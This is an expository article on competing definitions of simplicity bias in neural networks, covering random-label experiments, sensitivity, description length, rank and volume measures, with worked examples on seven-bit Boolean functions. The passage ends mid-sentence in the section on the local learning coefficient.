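# Competing definitions of simplicity bias in deep learning and the experiments that separate them

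## Why networks that can memorise their data still generalise

Simplicity bias is the tendency of a neural network, or of its training, to arrive at solutions that score low on some measure of complexity. Researchers use it to explain why very large networks predict well on new data even though they could have memorised their training data, but they disagree on the measure. Some call a solution simple when its output varies slowly with its input. Others call it simple when its weight matrices have low rank, when few of its units are active, when it has a short description, or when it occupies a large share of the space of weights. These properties often occur together, so evidence for one can be mistaken for evidence for another.

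A neural network computes a function from inputs, such as images, to outputs, such as labels. Its weights are the adjustable numbers that determine that function. Stochastic gradient descent (SGD), the usual training method, takes a small random batch of labelled examples and calculates how a small change in each weight would affect the error on that batch. It then moves all the weights slightly in the direction that lowers the error, and repeats the process many times. Training error is the share of training examples that the finished network gets wrong. Test error is the share it gets wrong among examples not used in training. Test error estimates the true risk, which is the probability of a mistake on a new example from the same source. A network generalises when its test error is close to its training error.

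Statistical learning theory attributes a small gap between training error and true risk to low capacity (Sterkenburg, Herrmann and Romeijn, 2026, *Benign interpolation and Occam's razor*). Capacity is the flexibility of the whole class of functions from which a learner chooses. A class with low capacity cannot fit arbitrary labels. Given enough examples, every function in such a class has a training error close to its true risk, so the gap is small whichever one the learner picks. For instance, few sets of a hundred points lie on a straight line, so a line through a hundred measurements probably reflects a real pattern.

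The networks in this debate are overparameterised, meaning they have more weights than training examples. Even with so many weights, their effective capacity would be low if SGD could reach only a small, inflexible part of what the weights can express. The classical explanation would then still hold.

### The random-label experiment

Zhang, Bengio and colleagues tested this possibility in *Understanding deep learning requires rethinking generalization* (2016). They took CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small colour photographs in ten classes, and replaced the label of each of the 50,000 training images with a random one. Then they trained several common architectures on these data, with the same optimiser and settings as before. A random label carries no information about any other, so a network can reach a low training error only by memorising. In the runs below, all explicit regularisers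 (additions to training meant to limit complexity) were off.

| Network | Weights | Test accuracy, true labels | Training accuracy, random labels | Test accuracy, random labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small Inception (convolutional) | 1,649,402 | 85.75% | 100% | 9.78% |
| Small AlexNet (convolutional) | 1,387,786 | 76.07% | 99.82% | 9.86% |
| Fully connected, three hidden layers | 1,735,178 | 52.39% | 100% | 10.48% |
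| Fully connected, one hidden layer | 1,209,866 | 50.51% | 99.34% | 10.61% |

Fitting the random labels took only a small constant factor longer than fitting the true ones. On ImageNet, with about 1.28 million training images in 1,000 classes, a larger Inception network fitted 95.2% of the random labels. Trained on the true labels without regularisers, it classified 59.8% of the test images correctly, compared with 0.1% for guessing. The team also randomised only part of the CIFAR-10 labels. As the proportion of random labels increased, training accuracy stayed perfect while test error rose steadily towards the 90% of random guessing, so the networks learned the remaining signal and also memorised the false labels.

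A generalisation guarantee that depends only on the architecture, the optimiser and the number of examples has to hold for both true and random labels. Random labels produce a gap of about 90 percentage points between training and test accuracy, so no such guarantee can show that the gap is small for true labels. Regularisers do not explain the small gap either. The small Inception network already generalised without them, reaching 85.75% test accuracy, and adding random cropping and weight decay (a penalty on large weights) raised this to 89.05%.

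Zhang and colleagues also proved that memorising requires few weights. A two-layer network with 2*n* + *d* weights can produce any outputs for *n* distinct inputs of dimension *d*. Its hidden units are ReLUs, which pass on positive values and output zero otherwise. The construction projects the inputs onto a line so that they all land at different points, and sets the threshold of one hidden unit just before each point. Each point along the line therefore activates one more unit than the point before it, and that unit's output weight can be set to correct the network's output there without changing its output at earlier points.

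The experiment rules out low capacity as an explanation, but it does not identify which property distinguishes the solutions on true labels from the ones that memorise. The team concluded that nobody had yet found a precise measure by which such networks are simple.

### Inductive bias and the no-free-lunch theorems

Many functions can fit the same training data, and inductive bias is whatever makes a learner prefer one of them over another. *Do deep neural networks have an inbuilt Occam's razor?* (Mingard, Rees and colleagues, 2023) shows how many functions can fit even in a small case. A Boolean function of seven bits has 128 possible inputs. If a learner trains on 64 of them, 2^64 functions, about 2 × 10^19, fit perfectly and differ only on the rest. A learner that picks among these at random does no better than chance on the other 64 inputs.

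No inductive bias helps on every problem. *The No Free Lunch Theorem, Kolmogorov Complexity* (Goldblum, Finzi and colleagues, 2023) restates a theorem by David Wolpert that every learner's accuracy on unseen examples averages 50% across all binary classification problems. This is because exactly half of the labellings that agree with the training data assign a 1 to any given unseen input. If a learner beats chance on some targets, it must fall below chance on others. The average gives every labelling equal weight, which assumes that past labels carry no information about future ones. On this assumption, as *No Free Lunch versus Occam's Razor in Supervised Learning* (2011) points out, the sky is as likely to be green as blue tomorrow, even after a thousand years of blue skies. A bias towards simple functions therefore helps only where the targets are simple in the same sense.

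Wilson (2025), in *Deep Learning is Not So Mysterious or Different*, argues that the random-label result does not require a new theory of generalisation. Wilson explains it with a soft inductive bias, which keeps every function in the class but prefers some to others, whereas a restriction bias removes functions, for example by allowing only quadratics. Wilson's main example is a high-degree polynomial with larger penalties on the coefficients of higher powers of *x*. When the data lie on a line, the fit uses the low powers and is straight, but the polynomial can still use the high powers to fit noise. Wilson also reports that a Gaussian process, a probability distribution over functions that is updated on data, reproduces the result on CIFAR-10 with partly random labels. It fits every label, and its test accuracy falls gradually as more labels are randomised, so this behaviour is not unique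 to neural networks.

The formal part of the argument uses a bound that is decades older than the puzzle. List the possible hypotheses and give each a prior probability *P*(*h*) before looking at the data. For error rates, with probability at least 1 − δ over the draw of *n* examples,

$$R(h) \le \hat{R}(h) + \sqrt{\frac{\ln(1/P(h)) + \ln(1/\delta)}{2n}},$$

where *R* is the true risk and *R̂* the training error. Suppose the prior halves with every extra bit in a hypothesis's description. With 50,000 examples and 95% confidence, a hypothesis of 1,400 bits then has a true risk at most about ten percentage points above its training error. A hypothesis that reproduces 50,000 random ten-way labels needs about 166,000 bits, and for it the bound exceeds 1 and guarantees nothing. The size of the class appears nowhere in the formula. The bound can thus tell true labels from random ones where capacity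 cannot.

Sterkenburg and colleagues object that the inequality holds for any prior, including one that favours long descriptions. They point out that it is tight only if the functions that fit real data are probable under the chosen prior, which is an assumption about the data. Their objection does not refute Wilson's main point that a learner with a soft bias can both memorise noise and generalise. But the bound does not explain why a bias towards simplicity, rather than some other bias, should suit photographs or text.

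### What a simplicity explanation has to establish

Explanations of this kind, on the analysis of Sterkenburg and colleagues, identify a bias in the learning algorithm, interpret it as a bias towards simplicity, and assume that such a bias is good. The last step is where they find a gap: without an argument, the word "simplicity" lends the assumption a force it has not earned. For a particular measure, the explanation comes down to three claims that one can check:

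1. One can compute the measure without knowing the test error.
2. Among the solutions that fit the training data, networks arrive at those with low values of the measure.
3. Real tasks have accurate solutions with low values of the same measure.

An explanation of why networks generalise is circular if it relies on test error. *Revisiting the Volume Hypothesis* (Pakman, Kreimer and Berchenko, 2026) raises this objection to the idea that solutions which generalise well fill most of the low-error part of weight space. Whether a solution generalises depends on the target, so as a basic explanation the idea is either ill-defined or a tautology. The share of weight space that computes a given function avoids this problem because it does not depend on any target.

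A simplicity measure can be computable and shown to be low in trained models, yet still fail to track generalisation. Zhang and colleagues fitted a linear model to MNIST, a set of handwritten digits, using a method that provably picks the exact fit with the smallest norm (the square root of the sum of squared weights). The norm was about 220 and the test error 1.2%. When they preprocessed the images with a wavelet transform, the norm rose to 390 but the test error fell to 0.6%. The preprocessing changed the features the model uses to describe an image, which changed which solutions have a small norm. Description length and the number of parameters also depend on the language chosen to describe a model. For example, the curves sin(α*x*) have a single parameter, but as a class they have infinite capacity.

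Goldblum and colleagues used trained networks to compress the labels of image datasets and of tables on many subjects. On most of the tables, and on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, the compressed labels took far fewer bits than a plain list, even counting the bits for the network. Random labels would almost never compress this well, so the result is good evidence that real labels have short descriptions. It does not show that real labels vary slowly with the input or that low-rank weights could produce them, so it cannot be combined with a proof that training favours low rank to explain generalisation.

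### Where the bias might come from, and what is simple

The architecture and the initial weights may supply a bias before training starts. A network with randomly drawn weights computes some functions far more often than others, and the probability of each function defines the prior over functions. In small networks on seven-bit inputs, Mingard and colleagues found that this probability falls roughly exponentially as the function's description grows longer. Any procedure that picked at random among the weights that fit the data would therefore also favour functions with short descriptions.

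The optimiser's path may also bias training towards simple solutions. Zhang and colleagues work through the clearest case, linear models. If SGD starts with all weights at zero, each step adds a multiple of a training input to the weight vector, so the final vector is a combination of training inputs. When there are more weights than examples, infinitely many vectors fit the data exactly, but only one of them is such a combination, and it has the smallest norm. SGD finds this vector even though the training objective doesn't reward small weights. Explicit regularisation, such as weight decay, does reward them, and an experimenter can switch it off.

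Separating the architecture's contribution from the optimiser's is harder. In earlier work that Pakman and colleagues review, one team drew random weights until the network fitted up to 32 examples, and the resulting networks generalised worse than networks trained with SGD. Another team, using larger data sets, estimated that most of the volume of weight space with low error generalises about as well as SGD or better. Pakman's group measured networks with two-valued weights on 30, 300 and 600 examples and found that SGD's advantage generally shrinks as the data grow. Whether the architecture or the optimiser contributes more to generalisation may well depend on the sample size.

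Researchers also use the word "simple" to describe different things. Frequency and description length are properties of the function, while norm and rank are properties of the weights. Many weight settings can compute the same function. For example, doubling the weights into a ReLU unit and halving the weights out of it generally changes the norm but not the function. "Simple" can also describe the statistics of the data that a network relies on. *There Will Be a Scientific Theory of Deep Learning* (Simon, Kunin and colleagues, 2026) describes how deep linear networks, which have several layers but no nonlinear units, learn the components of the correlation between inputs and outputs one at a time, strongest first. Simplicity in this sense depends on the data set, because a correlation that is strong in one collection of images may be weak in another.

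### The kernel and feature-learning regimes

How far the weights travel in training changes which biases appear. In the kernel regime, also known as lazy training, they move so little that the network behaves like its linear approximation around the initial weights θ₀:

$$f(x;\theta) \approx f(x;\theta_0) + \nabla_\theta f(x;\theta_0)\cdot(\theta-\theta_0).$$

The gradient at θ₀ acts as a fixed list of features, and training only finds coefficients for them. In the feature-learning (or rich) regime, the network's features change substantially during training. This usually requires small initial weights or a small multiplier on the output. Simon and colleagues show the difference by training a network of 200 hidden units to imitate a network with three. With an output multiplier of 0.1, the weights grew and clustered around the three directions that the smaller network uses. With a multiplier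 of 30, the weights barely moved, although the error still fell.

*Statistical Properties of Training & Generalization* (2026) reports that adapting features can greatly reduce the number of examples a network needs when its initial features suit the task badly. *Lazy vs hasty* (2022) reports that the tendency to learn easy examples before hard ones is also much more pronounced when networks learn features. However, in *Disentangling feature and lazy training in deep neural networks* (2019), Geiger, Spigler and colleagues found that fully connected networks generally did better in the kernel regime, while convolutional networks did better with feature learning. Applying a theorem about one regime to the other therefore requires separate support.

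### When two definitions come apart

An experiment separates two definitions of simplicity when the network could reach either of two solutions that fit the training data, and the definitions rank those solutions in opposite orders. *Kernel and Rich Regimes in Overparametrized Models* (Woodworth, Gunasekar and colleagues, 2020) analyses a model that meets these conditions, where only the scale of the initial weights decides which solution training reaches. The model is linear in its inputs, but each coefficient is a difference of two squared weights. Starting from very large weights, gradient descent reaches the exact fit with the smallest L2 norm, the same norm as in the MNIST example. Starting from very small weights, it reaches the one with the smallest L1 norm, the sum of the coefficients' absolute values, which favours solutions with many zero coefficients.

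The coefficients (1, 0) and (0.8, 0.4) both fit a single training example with inputs (2, 1) and label 2. The first solution is simpler by L1 norm (1 versus 1.2), but the second is simpler by L2 norm (about 0.89 versus 1). They predict 0 and 0.4 on a new input (0, 1), so the prediction shows which solution training found. If only *r* of *d* coefficients in the true rule are non-zero, the L1 solution needs on the order of *r* log *d* examples to generalise, while the L2 solution needs on the order of *d*. But Woodworth and colleagues show that the initial weights may have to be exponentially small before the L1 solution emerges, so training in practical experiments may produce a solution between the two.

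Parity, which is whether the number of 1s in a string of bits is odd, is simple if simplicity means a short description but complex if it means low sensitivity to the input. As Belis, Bowles and colleagues (2026) note in *Spectral methods*, it takes one line to state, yet flipping any single bit changes the answer. Suppose a network trains on the parity of 64 of the 128 seven-bit strings, chosen at random. Parity fits this data, but so does a lookup table that matches parity on those strings and gives answers chosen by coin toss on the rest. The table needs a far longer description, but on average only about 4.4 of the seven possible bit flips change its output, compared with all seven for parity. Accuracy near 100% on the other 64 strings would be evidence for description length. Accuracy at chance would be evidence against it, but a learner with no bias would also score at chance, so one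 would still have to measure the learned function's sensitivity to tell whether the network favoured low sensitivity.

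## What each measure calls simple, worked out on the same functions

Functions from seven bits to one bit are small enough to work out by hand, yet they separate several definitions of simplicity. A list of 128 output bits, one for each input, specifies each function, so there are 2^128 functions. Four of them make good test cases. The single-bit function outputs the first bit of the input. Majority outputs the value that at least four of the seven bits share. Parity outputs 1 when the number of 1s in the input is odd. The random table sets each output by coin toss.

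### Frequency

A Fourier transform breaks a function into waves. Each wave has a frequency, which is how often it rises and falls over a given distance, and a coefficient, which is how much of that wave the function contains. For a function *f* of real-valued inputs, the coefficient at frequency *k* is

$$\tilde f(k)=\int f(x)\,e^{-ik\cdot x}\,dx.$$

A function is simple in this sense when its large coefficients belong to low frequencies, so that its output changes slowly as the input changes. Lee, Hwang and colleagues (2024), in *SimBa*, reduce the transform to one number, the average frequency weighted by the size of the coefficients:

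$$c(f)=\frac{\sum_k k\,|\tilde f(k)|}{\sum_k |\tilde f(k)|}.$$

To estimate it, they evaluate networks with two inputs at 90,000 points on a square grid and apply a discrete Fourier transform, the version for sampled data. A grid is impossible for images because a CIFAR-10 photograph has 3,072 numbers, so even two points along each dimension would make 2^3072 points.

Fridovich-Keil, Gontijo-Lopes and Roelofs (2021), in *Spectral Bias in Practice*, sample along straight lines between pairs of images instead. The points on the line between images *X*₀ and *X*₁ are blends of the two:

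$$X_\lambda=\lambda X_1+(1-\lambda)X_0,\qquad 0\le\lambda\le 1.$$

They take evenly spaced blends, typically 50 to 100 per line, and record the probability that the network assigns to each class. They then apply a one-dimensional Fourier transform to these sequences. The score is the share of the total coefficient size at frequencies above 0.05, or one oscillation per 20 blends. They checked the method on artificial functions of known frequency, and the score rose with the frequency.

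The result depends on which lines one samples. During training on CIFAR-10, the score fell (the network's function became smoother) along lines between images of the same class and rose (it became rougher) along lines between images of different classes. A single average would hide this difference. The score also partly reflects behaviour on blended images, which the network would never receive in use.

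Fridovich-Keil and colleagues used a second method, which needs no lines. They added a wave of known frequency to the training labels and measured how readily the network fitted it. This method requires training a new network for each frequency, and it changes the training data.

The frequency of a function differs from the frequency of an image. A picture of gravel has fine texture, so it has high image frequencies, but a network's output may still change slowly as the picture blends into another.

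### Degree and average sensitivity

For bits written as +1 and −1, products of bits take the place of waves. Let χ_S(*x*) be the product of the bits in a set *S*, which is the parity of those bits. Every function of *n* bits is a unique sum of such products,

$$f(x)=\sum_{S}\hat f(S)\,\chi_S(x),$$

where the coefficient f̂(*S*) is the average of *f*(*x*)χ_S(*x*) over all inputs. The degree of a product is the number of bits in *S*. Flipping any of those bits reverses the product's sign, so products of many bits vary quickly. In the terms of *Random Spiking Neural Networks are Stable and Spectrally Simple* (2025), low-degree products are the low frequencies and high-degree products the high ones. The polynomial degree of *f* is the largest degree that has a non-zero coefficient.

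Average sensitivity is the average number of single-bit flips that change the output. Hahn and Rofin (2024), in *Why are Sensitive Functions Hard for Transformers?*, use a formula that also covers real-valued outputs:

$$\mathrm{as}(f)=\frac{1}{2^n}\sum_{x}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\tfrac14\left|f(x)-f(x^{\oplus i})\right|^2,$$

where *x*^⊕i is the input *x* with bit *i* flipped. If the outputs are +1 and −1, each flip that changes the output adds 1 and every other flip adds 0.

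The single-bit function changes only when its bit flips, so it scores 1. Parity changes with every flip and scores 7, the maximum. In a random table, each flip changes the output half the time on average, so the expected score is 3.5, and most random tables fall between 3.2 and 3.8. A single flip can change the majority only when the vote is four to three, which happens on 70 of the 128 inputs. On each of these, flipping any of the four bits on the winning side changes the result, so majority scores 4 × 70/128 = 2.1875.

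Average sensitivity is also an average frequency, as *Analysis of Boolean Functions* (2012) shows. Flipping bit *i* reverses the sign of every product that contains it and leaves the others alone, so

$$f(x)-f(x^{\oplus i})=2\sum_{S\ni i}\hat f(S)\,\chi_S(x).$$

Now square both sides, divide by four and average over all inputs. On the left, this gives the share of inputs on which flipping bit *i* changes the output. On the right, it gives the sum of f̂(*S*)² over the sets that contain *i*, because the product of two different χ's averages to zero. Adding the results for all *n* bits counts each set once for every bit it contains:

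$$\mathrm{as}(f)=\sum_S |S|\,\hat f(S)^2.$$

For a function with values +1 and −1, the squared coefficients add up to 1, so the right-hand side is a weighted mean of the degrees. It has the same form as Lee and colleagues' average frequency, except that its weights are squared coefficients. Frequency, degree and sensitivity therefore belong to one family of measures. Evidence that a network prefers low sensitivity on bits is also evidence that it prefers low frequency, so the two are not independent support.

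Measures in this family can still give conflicting results, because some depend on the average degree and others on the highest. About 68.4% of majority's squared weight lies on single bits, 13.7% on products of three, 8.2% on products of five and 9.8% on the product of all seven. The weighted mean degree is 2.19, but the highest, which is the polynomial degree, is 7, the same as parity's.

Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying and Optimizing Simplicity via Polynomial Representations*, avoid this problem for networks with real-valued inputs. They fit a polynomial to the network's output along lines between data points, and average the degrees in proportion to the size of the fitted coefficients *c*_k:

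$$\mathrm{ED}_{\mathrm{norm}}=\frac{\sum_k k\,|c_k|}{\sum_k |c_k|}.$$

A tiny coefficient on a high power hardly affects this "effective degree", although it would determine the ordinary degree. Another version omits the denominator. It doubles if all the network's outputs double, so it partly measures how large the outputs are.

Average sensitivity can hide a few highly sensitive inputs. According to *Simplicity Bias in Transformers and their Ability to Learn Sparse Boolean Functions* (2022), sensitivity is the counterpart of smoothness for functions of bits, and measures of sensitivity are polynomially related to degree and decision-tree depth (the number of bits one may have to read, one at a time, to know the output). These relations hold for sensitivity at the most sensitive input, not for average sensitivity. For example, the function that outputs 1 only when all seven bits are 1 has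 an average sensitivity of 14/128, about 0.11, but its degree and decision-tree depth are both 7.

*Noise Stability of Transformer Models* (2026) raises two further objections to average sensitivity. The theory is difficult to extend from bits to real-valued functions, and the measure fits language models poorly. The first and last tokens (words or word fragments) of a text consistently influence these models most, but average sensitivity cannot show this because it sums over all positions.

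Noise stability measures how consistent a function's output is when many input bits can change at once. Each bit is kept with probability ρ and otherwise replaced by a coin toss, and noise stability is the average product of the outputs before and after. In Fourier terms, it is the sum of ρ^|S| f̂(*S*)², so high-degree products count for less. At ρ = 0.9, it is 0.90 for the single bit, 0.81 for majority, about 0.70 for a random table and 0.48 for parity. Higher values mean simpler functions, so this measure ranks the four in the same order as average sensitivity does.

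### Description length

Kolmogorov complexity is the length of the shortest computer program that produces a given object. No procedure can compute it for every object, but the length of any program that produces the object is an upper limit. If `x` is a list of seven bits, the Python expressions `x[0]`, `sum(x)>3` and `sum(x)%2` compute the single-bit, majority and parity functions. At eight bits per character, they take 32, 64 and 64 bits.

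Almost no random table has a program much shorter than the table. There are 2^128 tables but fewer than 2^118 programs shorter than 118 bits, so fewer than one table in a thousand has such a program. A typical random table therefore needs a program of about 128 bits. The gap between random tables and parity grows quickly with the number of input bits. With 20 input bits, a random table needs a program of about a million bits, while the program for parity stays the same length.

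Lempel-Ziv complexity is a computable stand-in for Kolmogorov complexity. One common version reads a string from left to right and divides it into phrases, where each phrase is the shortest substring that does not also begin at an earlier position. The complexity is based on the number of phrases, so a repetitive string scores low. *Model selection in hybrid quantum neural networks* (2026) points out that a model must first be turned into a string. For a function of bits, the list of outputs can serve as that string. *Do Quantum Neural Networks have Simplicity Bias?* (2024) applies the measure to Boolean functions to compare their complexity with their probability.

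With the inputs in counting order, from 0000000 to 1111111, the single bit gives 64 zeros followed by 64 ones, which make three phrases. Parity gives 13 phrases, but listing all the inputs with an even number of 1s first would reduce this to three, because parity's outputs would then also be 64 zeros followed by 64 ones. Lempel-Ziv complexity also detects only repetition. A short program can generate the binary digits of π, but they contain few long repeats, so the measure does not distinguish them from coin tosses.

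Programs and phrases describe a function alone. A two-part code describes a data set with the help of a function. Marty, Elmoznino and colleagues (2026), in *A Compression Perspective on Simplicity Bias*, write the cost of sending the labels *y* to someone who already has the inputs *x* as

$$J(p,D)=L(p)+\sum_{(x,y)\in D}-\log_2 p(y\mid x).$$

*L*(*p*) is the number of bits needed to describe the model *p*, and the sum is the number needed to correct its predictions. A label to which the model assigned probability 1/2 adds one bit to the sum, and a label it predicted with certainty adds none.

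The best model under this code depends on the amount of data. Suppose a 100-bit rule predicts 90% of the labels correctly, and a 1,000-bit rule predicts all of them. Correcting the short rule's errors takes about 0.47 bits per label, so the short rule has the smaller total code length until there are about 1,900 examples. A learner that minimises total code length can therefore switch to a more complex rule when it gets more data, without any change in its bias.

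The difficult term is *L*(*p*), because nobody knows the shortest description of a trained network. Storing every weight at full precision would give an enormous upper limit. Prequential code length avoids the problem by sending labels one after another, each predicted by a model trained on the labels already sent:

$$L_{\mathrm{preq}}=\sum_{i=1}^{N}-\log_2 p\left(y_i\mid x_i;\ \text{model trained on examples }1,\dots,i-1\right).$$

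The receiver can train the same model on the same labels, so the sender doesn't have to send the weights. In practice, the sender transmits the labels in blocks, and both sides retrain once per block. Subtracting the number of bits the labels would take under the final model from the total number sent gives an estimate of *L*(*p*). This estimate is small if the learner finds the rule after a few examples and much larger if it finds the rule late.

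The estimate depends on the learner as well as the rule. If a learner never discovers parity, each label takes about one bit to encode, so parity has the same code length as a random table. This matters in practice because Hahn and Rofin report that transformers have persistent difficulty with parity.

### Logical formulas, and the four functions side by side

Another measure of a function's complexity is the number of terms in its shortest formula in disjunctive normal form (DNF). A DNF formula joins terms by OR, and each term joins some of the bits, or their negations, by AND. A single ReLU unit can compute one term, so a function with a short formula also has a network with few units and a modest weight norm.

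The single bit needs one term, and majority needs 35, one for each way of choosing four of the seven bits. A term that covered two of the 35 inputs with exactly four 1s would also cover the input that has only the 1s they share. Majority outputs 0 on that input, so each of the 35 needs its own term.

Seven-bit parity needs a DNF with 64 terms. A term that leaves out a bit is true on two inputs that differ only in that bit, but parity gives those inputs different outputs. Every term must therefore mention all seven bits, so it covers only one input, and parity outputs 1 on 64 inputs. *CNF Encodings of Parity* (2022) gives this argument for CNF, an AND of ORs, and attributes the result to parity's high sensitivity. *Formalizing PARITY Circuit Lower Bounds in Lean* (2026) contains a computer-checked proof that a DNF for parity on *n* bits needs at least 2^(n−1) terms.

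No function of seven bits needs more terms than parity. The 128 inputs form 64 pairs that differ only in the last bit, and one term can cover all the inputs in a pair whose output is 1. In a random table, a quarter of the pairs contain no 1 and need no term, so 48 terms are enough on average.

| Function of seven bits | Polynomial degree | Average sensitivity | Description length | DNF terms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
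| Single bit | 1 | 1 | Short: `x[0]` | 1 |
| Majority | 7 | 2.19 | Short: `sum(x)>3` | 35 |
| Parity | 7 | 7 | Short: `sum(x)%2` | 64 |
| Random table | Usually 7 | About 3.5 | About 128 bits | 48 or fewer on average |

Parity is more complex than the random table by average sensitivity and DNF length, but simpler by description length. The single bit and majority are simpler than the random table by both average sensitivity and description length, so if a network learns either of them in preference to a random table, we can't tell from that whether it favours low sensitivity or short descriptions.

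Low sensitivity does not guarantee a short description either. A table of 108 zeros and 20 ones at random positions has an expected average sensitivity of about 1.86, which is lower than majority's. But specifying where the ones are takes about 77 bits, and no short program can generate those positions.

### Why description length depends on the language

DNF length is itself a description length, in a language that allows only two layers of AND and OR. Parity is long in this language because the language lacks exclusive-or, which is true when exactly one of two inputs is true. With exclusive-or, parity takes only six operations.

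Yang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Recursive Language Models Generalize Out of Domain*, give a general definition that covers all such languages. A complexity measure assigns each function *f* a length ℓ(*f*) such that

$$\sum_f 2^{-\ell(f)}\le 1.$$

This is the Kraft inequality, the condition under which a code can give every function a binary codeword that does not begin with another function's codeword. It implies that in every language at most 2^*k* functions can have descriptions of *k* bits or fewer, but it does not determine which functions those are.

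By a classical theorem, the lengths of an object's shortest programs in two general-purpose programming languages differ by at most a constant, because an interpreter for one language can be written in the other and adds a fixed length to every program. The constant hardly matters for an object of a billion bits, but it can change which of two functions of seven bits counts as simpler, since the truth table of each has only 128 bits and a Python interpreter takes far more. One could also add a particular random table to Python as a built-in function with a short name, and that table would then be simpler than parity. A claim that a small function has a short description is therefore testable only if the researcher fixes the language before looking at what the network learned.

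Description lengths in restricted languages can differ by more than a constant. Yang and colleagues say that one language dominates another if its description of any function is at most a fixed number of times longer than the other's. Python dominates DNF, apart from small overheads, because a program can contain the formula. DNF does not dominate Python, because the DNF formula for parity doubles in length with every added bit. A function with low complexity in a restricted language therefore also has a short program, but the reverse may not hold.

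Yang and colleagues show that moving to a dominating language changes the standard generalisation bound by only a constant factor. They add that the shortest rule that fits the data may still differ between the languages. The two rules can then both predict well on data like the training set but disagree elsewhere.

For a neural network, the relevant language includes whatever the architecture and training make easy to express. Marty and colleagues acknowledge this dependence in their definition of *L*(*p*), because a learning algorithm can contain prior knowledge about the task. A convolutional network applies the same small filter at every position in an image, so it can express "this pattern, anywhere" concisely, while a fully connected network has to store the pattern separately for each position.

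### Rank, effective rank and weight norm

The rank of a matrix is the number of independent directions in its output. It equals the number of non-zero singular values, which are the factors by which the matrix stretches or shrinks certain perpendicular directions. A layer whose weight matrix has rank 1 reduces every input to a single number before passing anything on.

Trained matrices almost never have singular values of exactly zero, so researchers usually report a smooth version. Let σ̄ᵢ be the *i*-th singular value divided by the sum of all of them. The effective rank, in the original form that *The Grokked Illusion* (2026) uses, is

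$$\mathrm{ER}(W)=\exp\Big(-\sum_i \bar\sigma_i\ln\bar\sigma_i\Big).$$

The effective rank equals *d* when *d* singular values are equal and the rest are zero, and it approaches 1 when a single one dominates. A matrix with singular values 10, 1 and 0.1 has rank 3 but an effective rank of about 1.42. *The Low-Rank Simplicity Bias in Deep Networks* (Huh, Mobahi and colleagues, 2021) leaves out the exponential, so its values are logarithms of the ones here and need converting before the two can be compared.

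Rank and description length give conflicting results for matrices, much as sensitivity and description length do for parity. The table compares three 100 × 100 matrices, with each random number stored in 16 bits.

| Matrix | Rank | Effective rank | Description length |
|---|---|---|---|
| Identity (copies its input) | 100 | 100 | Short: `eye(100)` |
| Product of a random column and a random row | 1 | 1 | About 3,200 bits |
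| Independent random entries | 100 | About 80 | About 160,000 bits |

The identity matrix has the highest possible effective rank, above the fully random matrix, but one short command creates it. The rank-one matrix has the lowest effective rank, but describing it takes 200 random numbers. Among matrices with no other pattern, description length does increase with rank, because a matrix of low rank *r* takes about 200*r* numbers to specify. Rank does not capture any other kind of regularity, such as repeated entries or a diagonal structure.

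The choice of matrix also matters. For nonlinear networks, Huh and colleagues measure the features in the last hidden layer rather than the weights. They compute the cosine similarity between the features of every pair of test inputs, then find the effective rank of the resulting matrix. They state that their claims are only about the simplicity of the features, not that of the function.

Suppose the last hidden layer of a network with seven-bit inputs already contains the answer as a single number, +1 or −1. Every cosine similarity is then +1 or −1, and the table of similarities has rank 1. This is true for the single bit, parity and the random table, so low-rank features do not imply a function with low sensitivity or a short description.

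Weight norm measures size rather than the number of directions. For a network with weight matrices *W*⁽ˡ⁾, it is the norm from the MNIST example, taken over all the matrices together:

$$\lVert W\rVert_F=\Big(\sum_\ell \lVert W^{(\ell)}\rVert_F^2\Big)^{1/2}.$$

Multiplying a matrix by ten multiplies its norm by ten but leaves its rank and effective rank unchanged. The norm can also depend on the size of the initial weights. *Do Deep Networks Forget Initialization?* (Das, Beneventano and colleagues, 2026) tests this by training CIFAR-10 image classifiers from initial weights of different sizes. With plain SGD at a low learning rate, larger initial weights led to larger final norms, even when the networks had fitted nearly all the training labels. With Adam, an optimiser that adapts the step size for each weight, the final norms moved towards a common range. A difference in norm between two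 networks may therefore come from the initial scale or the optimiser rather than from the rules they learned.

### Effective units and kinks

*Saddle-to-Saddle Dynamics Explains A Simplicity Bias Across Neural Network Architectures* (Zhang, Saxe and Latham, 2025) calls a solution simple when few units would be enough to compute it, even if the network has many more. For example, a network with a thousand hidden units may compute a function that three could compute. A unit is a hidden neuron in a fully connected network, a kernel (the small filter that slides across an image) in a convolutional network, or an attention head (a component that combines information from different positions) in a transformer. In a linear network, the number of units needed is the rank of the map from inputs to outputs. In a ReLU network with one input, it corresponds to the number of kinks, the points where the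 slope changes.

For the seven-bit functions, let *s* be the number of 1s in the input. One ReLU unit can compute the single bit. Two can compute majority, because the output has to change only once, between *s* = 3 and *s* = 4. Parity switches at every step from *s* = 0 to *s* = 7, and seven units can produce this zigzag:

$$f(s)=-1+2\,\mathrm{ReLU}(s)-4\,\mathrm{ReLU}(s-1)+4\,\mathrm{ReLU}(s-2)-\dots+4\,\mathrm{ReLU}(s-6).$$

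Parity is fairly simple by number of units, since this network computes it with seven, while the memorising construction of Zhang, Bengio and colleagues would use 128 for a random table. The parity network's first-layer weights also have rank 1, because all seven units add up the same bits and differ only in their thresholds. Yet parity has the highest possible sensitivity for a function of seven bits, so a network with few units and low-rank weights can still compute a highly sensitive function.

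The number of effective units depends on the type of unit, just as description length depends on the language. A single cosine unit could compute parity, because cos(π*s*) alternates between 1 and −1. The measure also ignores how much information each unit contains, so a unit with 3,072 arbitrary weights counts the same as one that reads a single pixel.

Many units in a trained network may be nearly but not exactly redundant, so a researcher who counts effective units has to choose how similar two units must be to count as one.

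### Volume and the local learning coefficient

The volume of a function is its share of the space of weights, which is the probability *P*(*f*) that the prior over functions gives it. Taking −log₂ *P*(*f*) converts this probability into a length in bits. If one random network in a thousand computes a function, its length is about 10 bits. These lengths satisfy the Kraft inequality, so they are description lengths in a language that the architecture and the distribution of the initial weights define. Experiments are needed to determine whether functions with large volume also have short programs.

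The direct way to estimate a function's volume is to draw random networks and count how many compute it. A billion draws will usually miss a function whose probability is far below one in a billion, or about 30 bits, so this method can't measure a function that takes 128 bits. Real-valued outputs add another problem, because almost no two settings of the weights give exactly the same outputs. Researchers therefore measure *V*(ε), the volume of weights near a trained solution *w*\* whose loss (the measure of error that training minimises) is at most ε above that of *w*\*.

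Volume measured in this way depends on the choice of ε. Lau, Furman and colleagues (2023), in *The Local Learning Coefficient*, remove the dependence by measuring how fast the volume shrinks as the tolerance does. Apart from a possible logarithmic factor,

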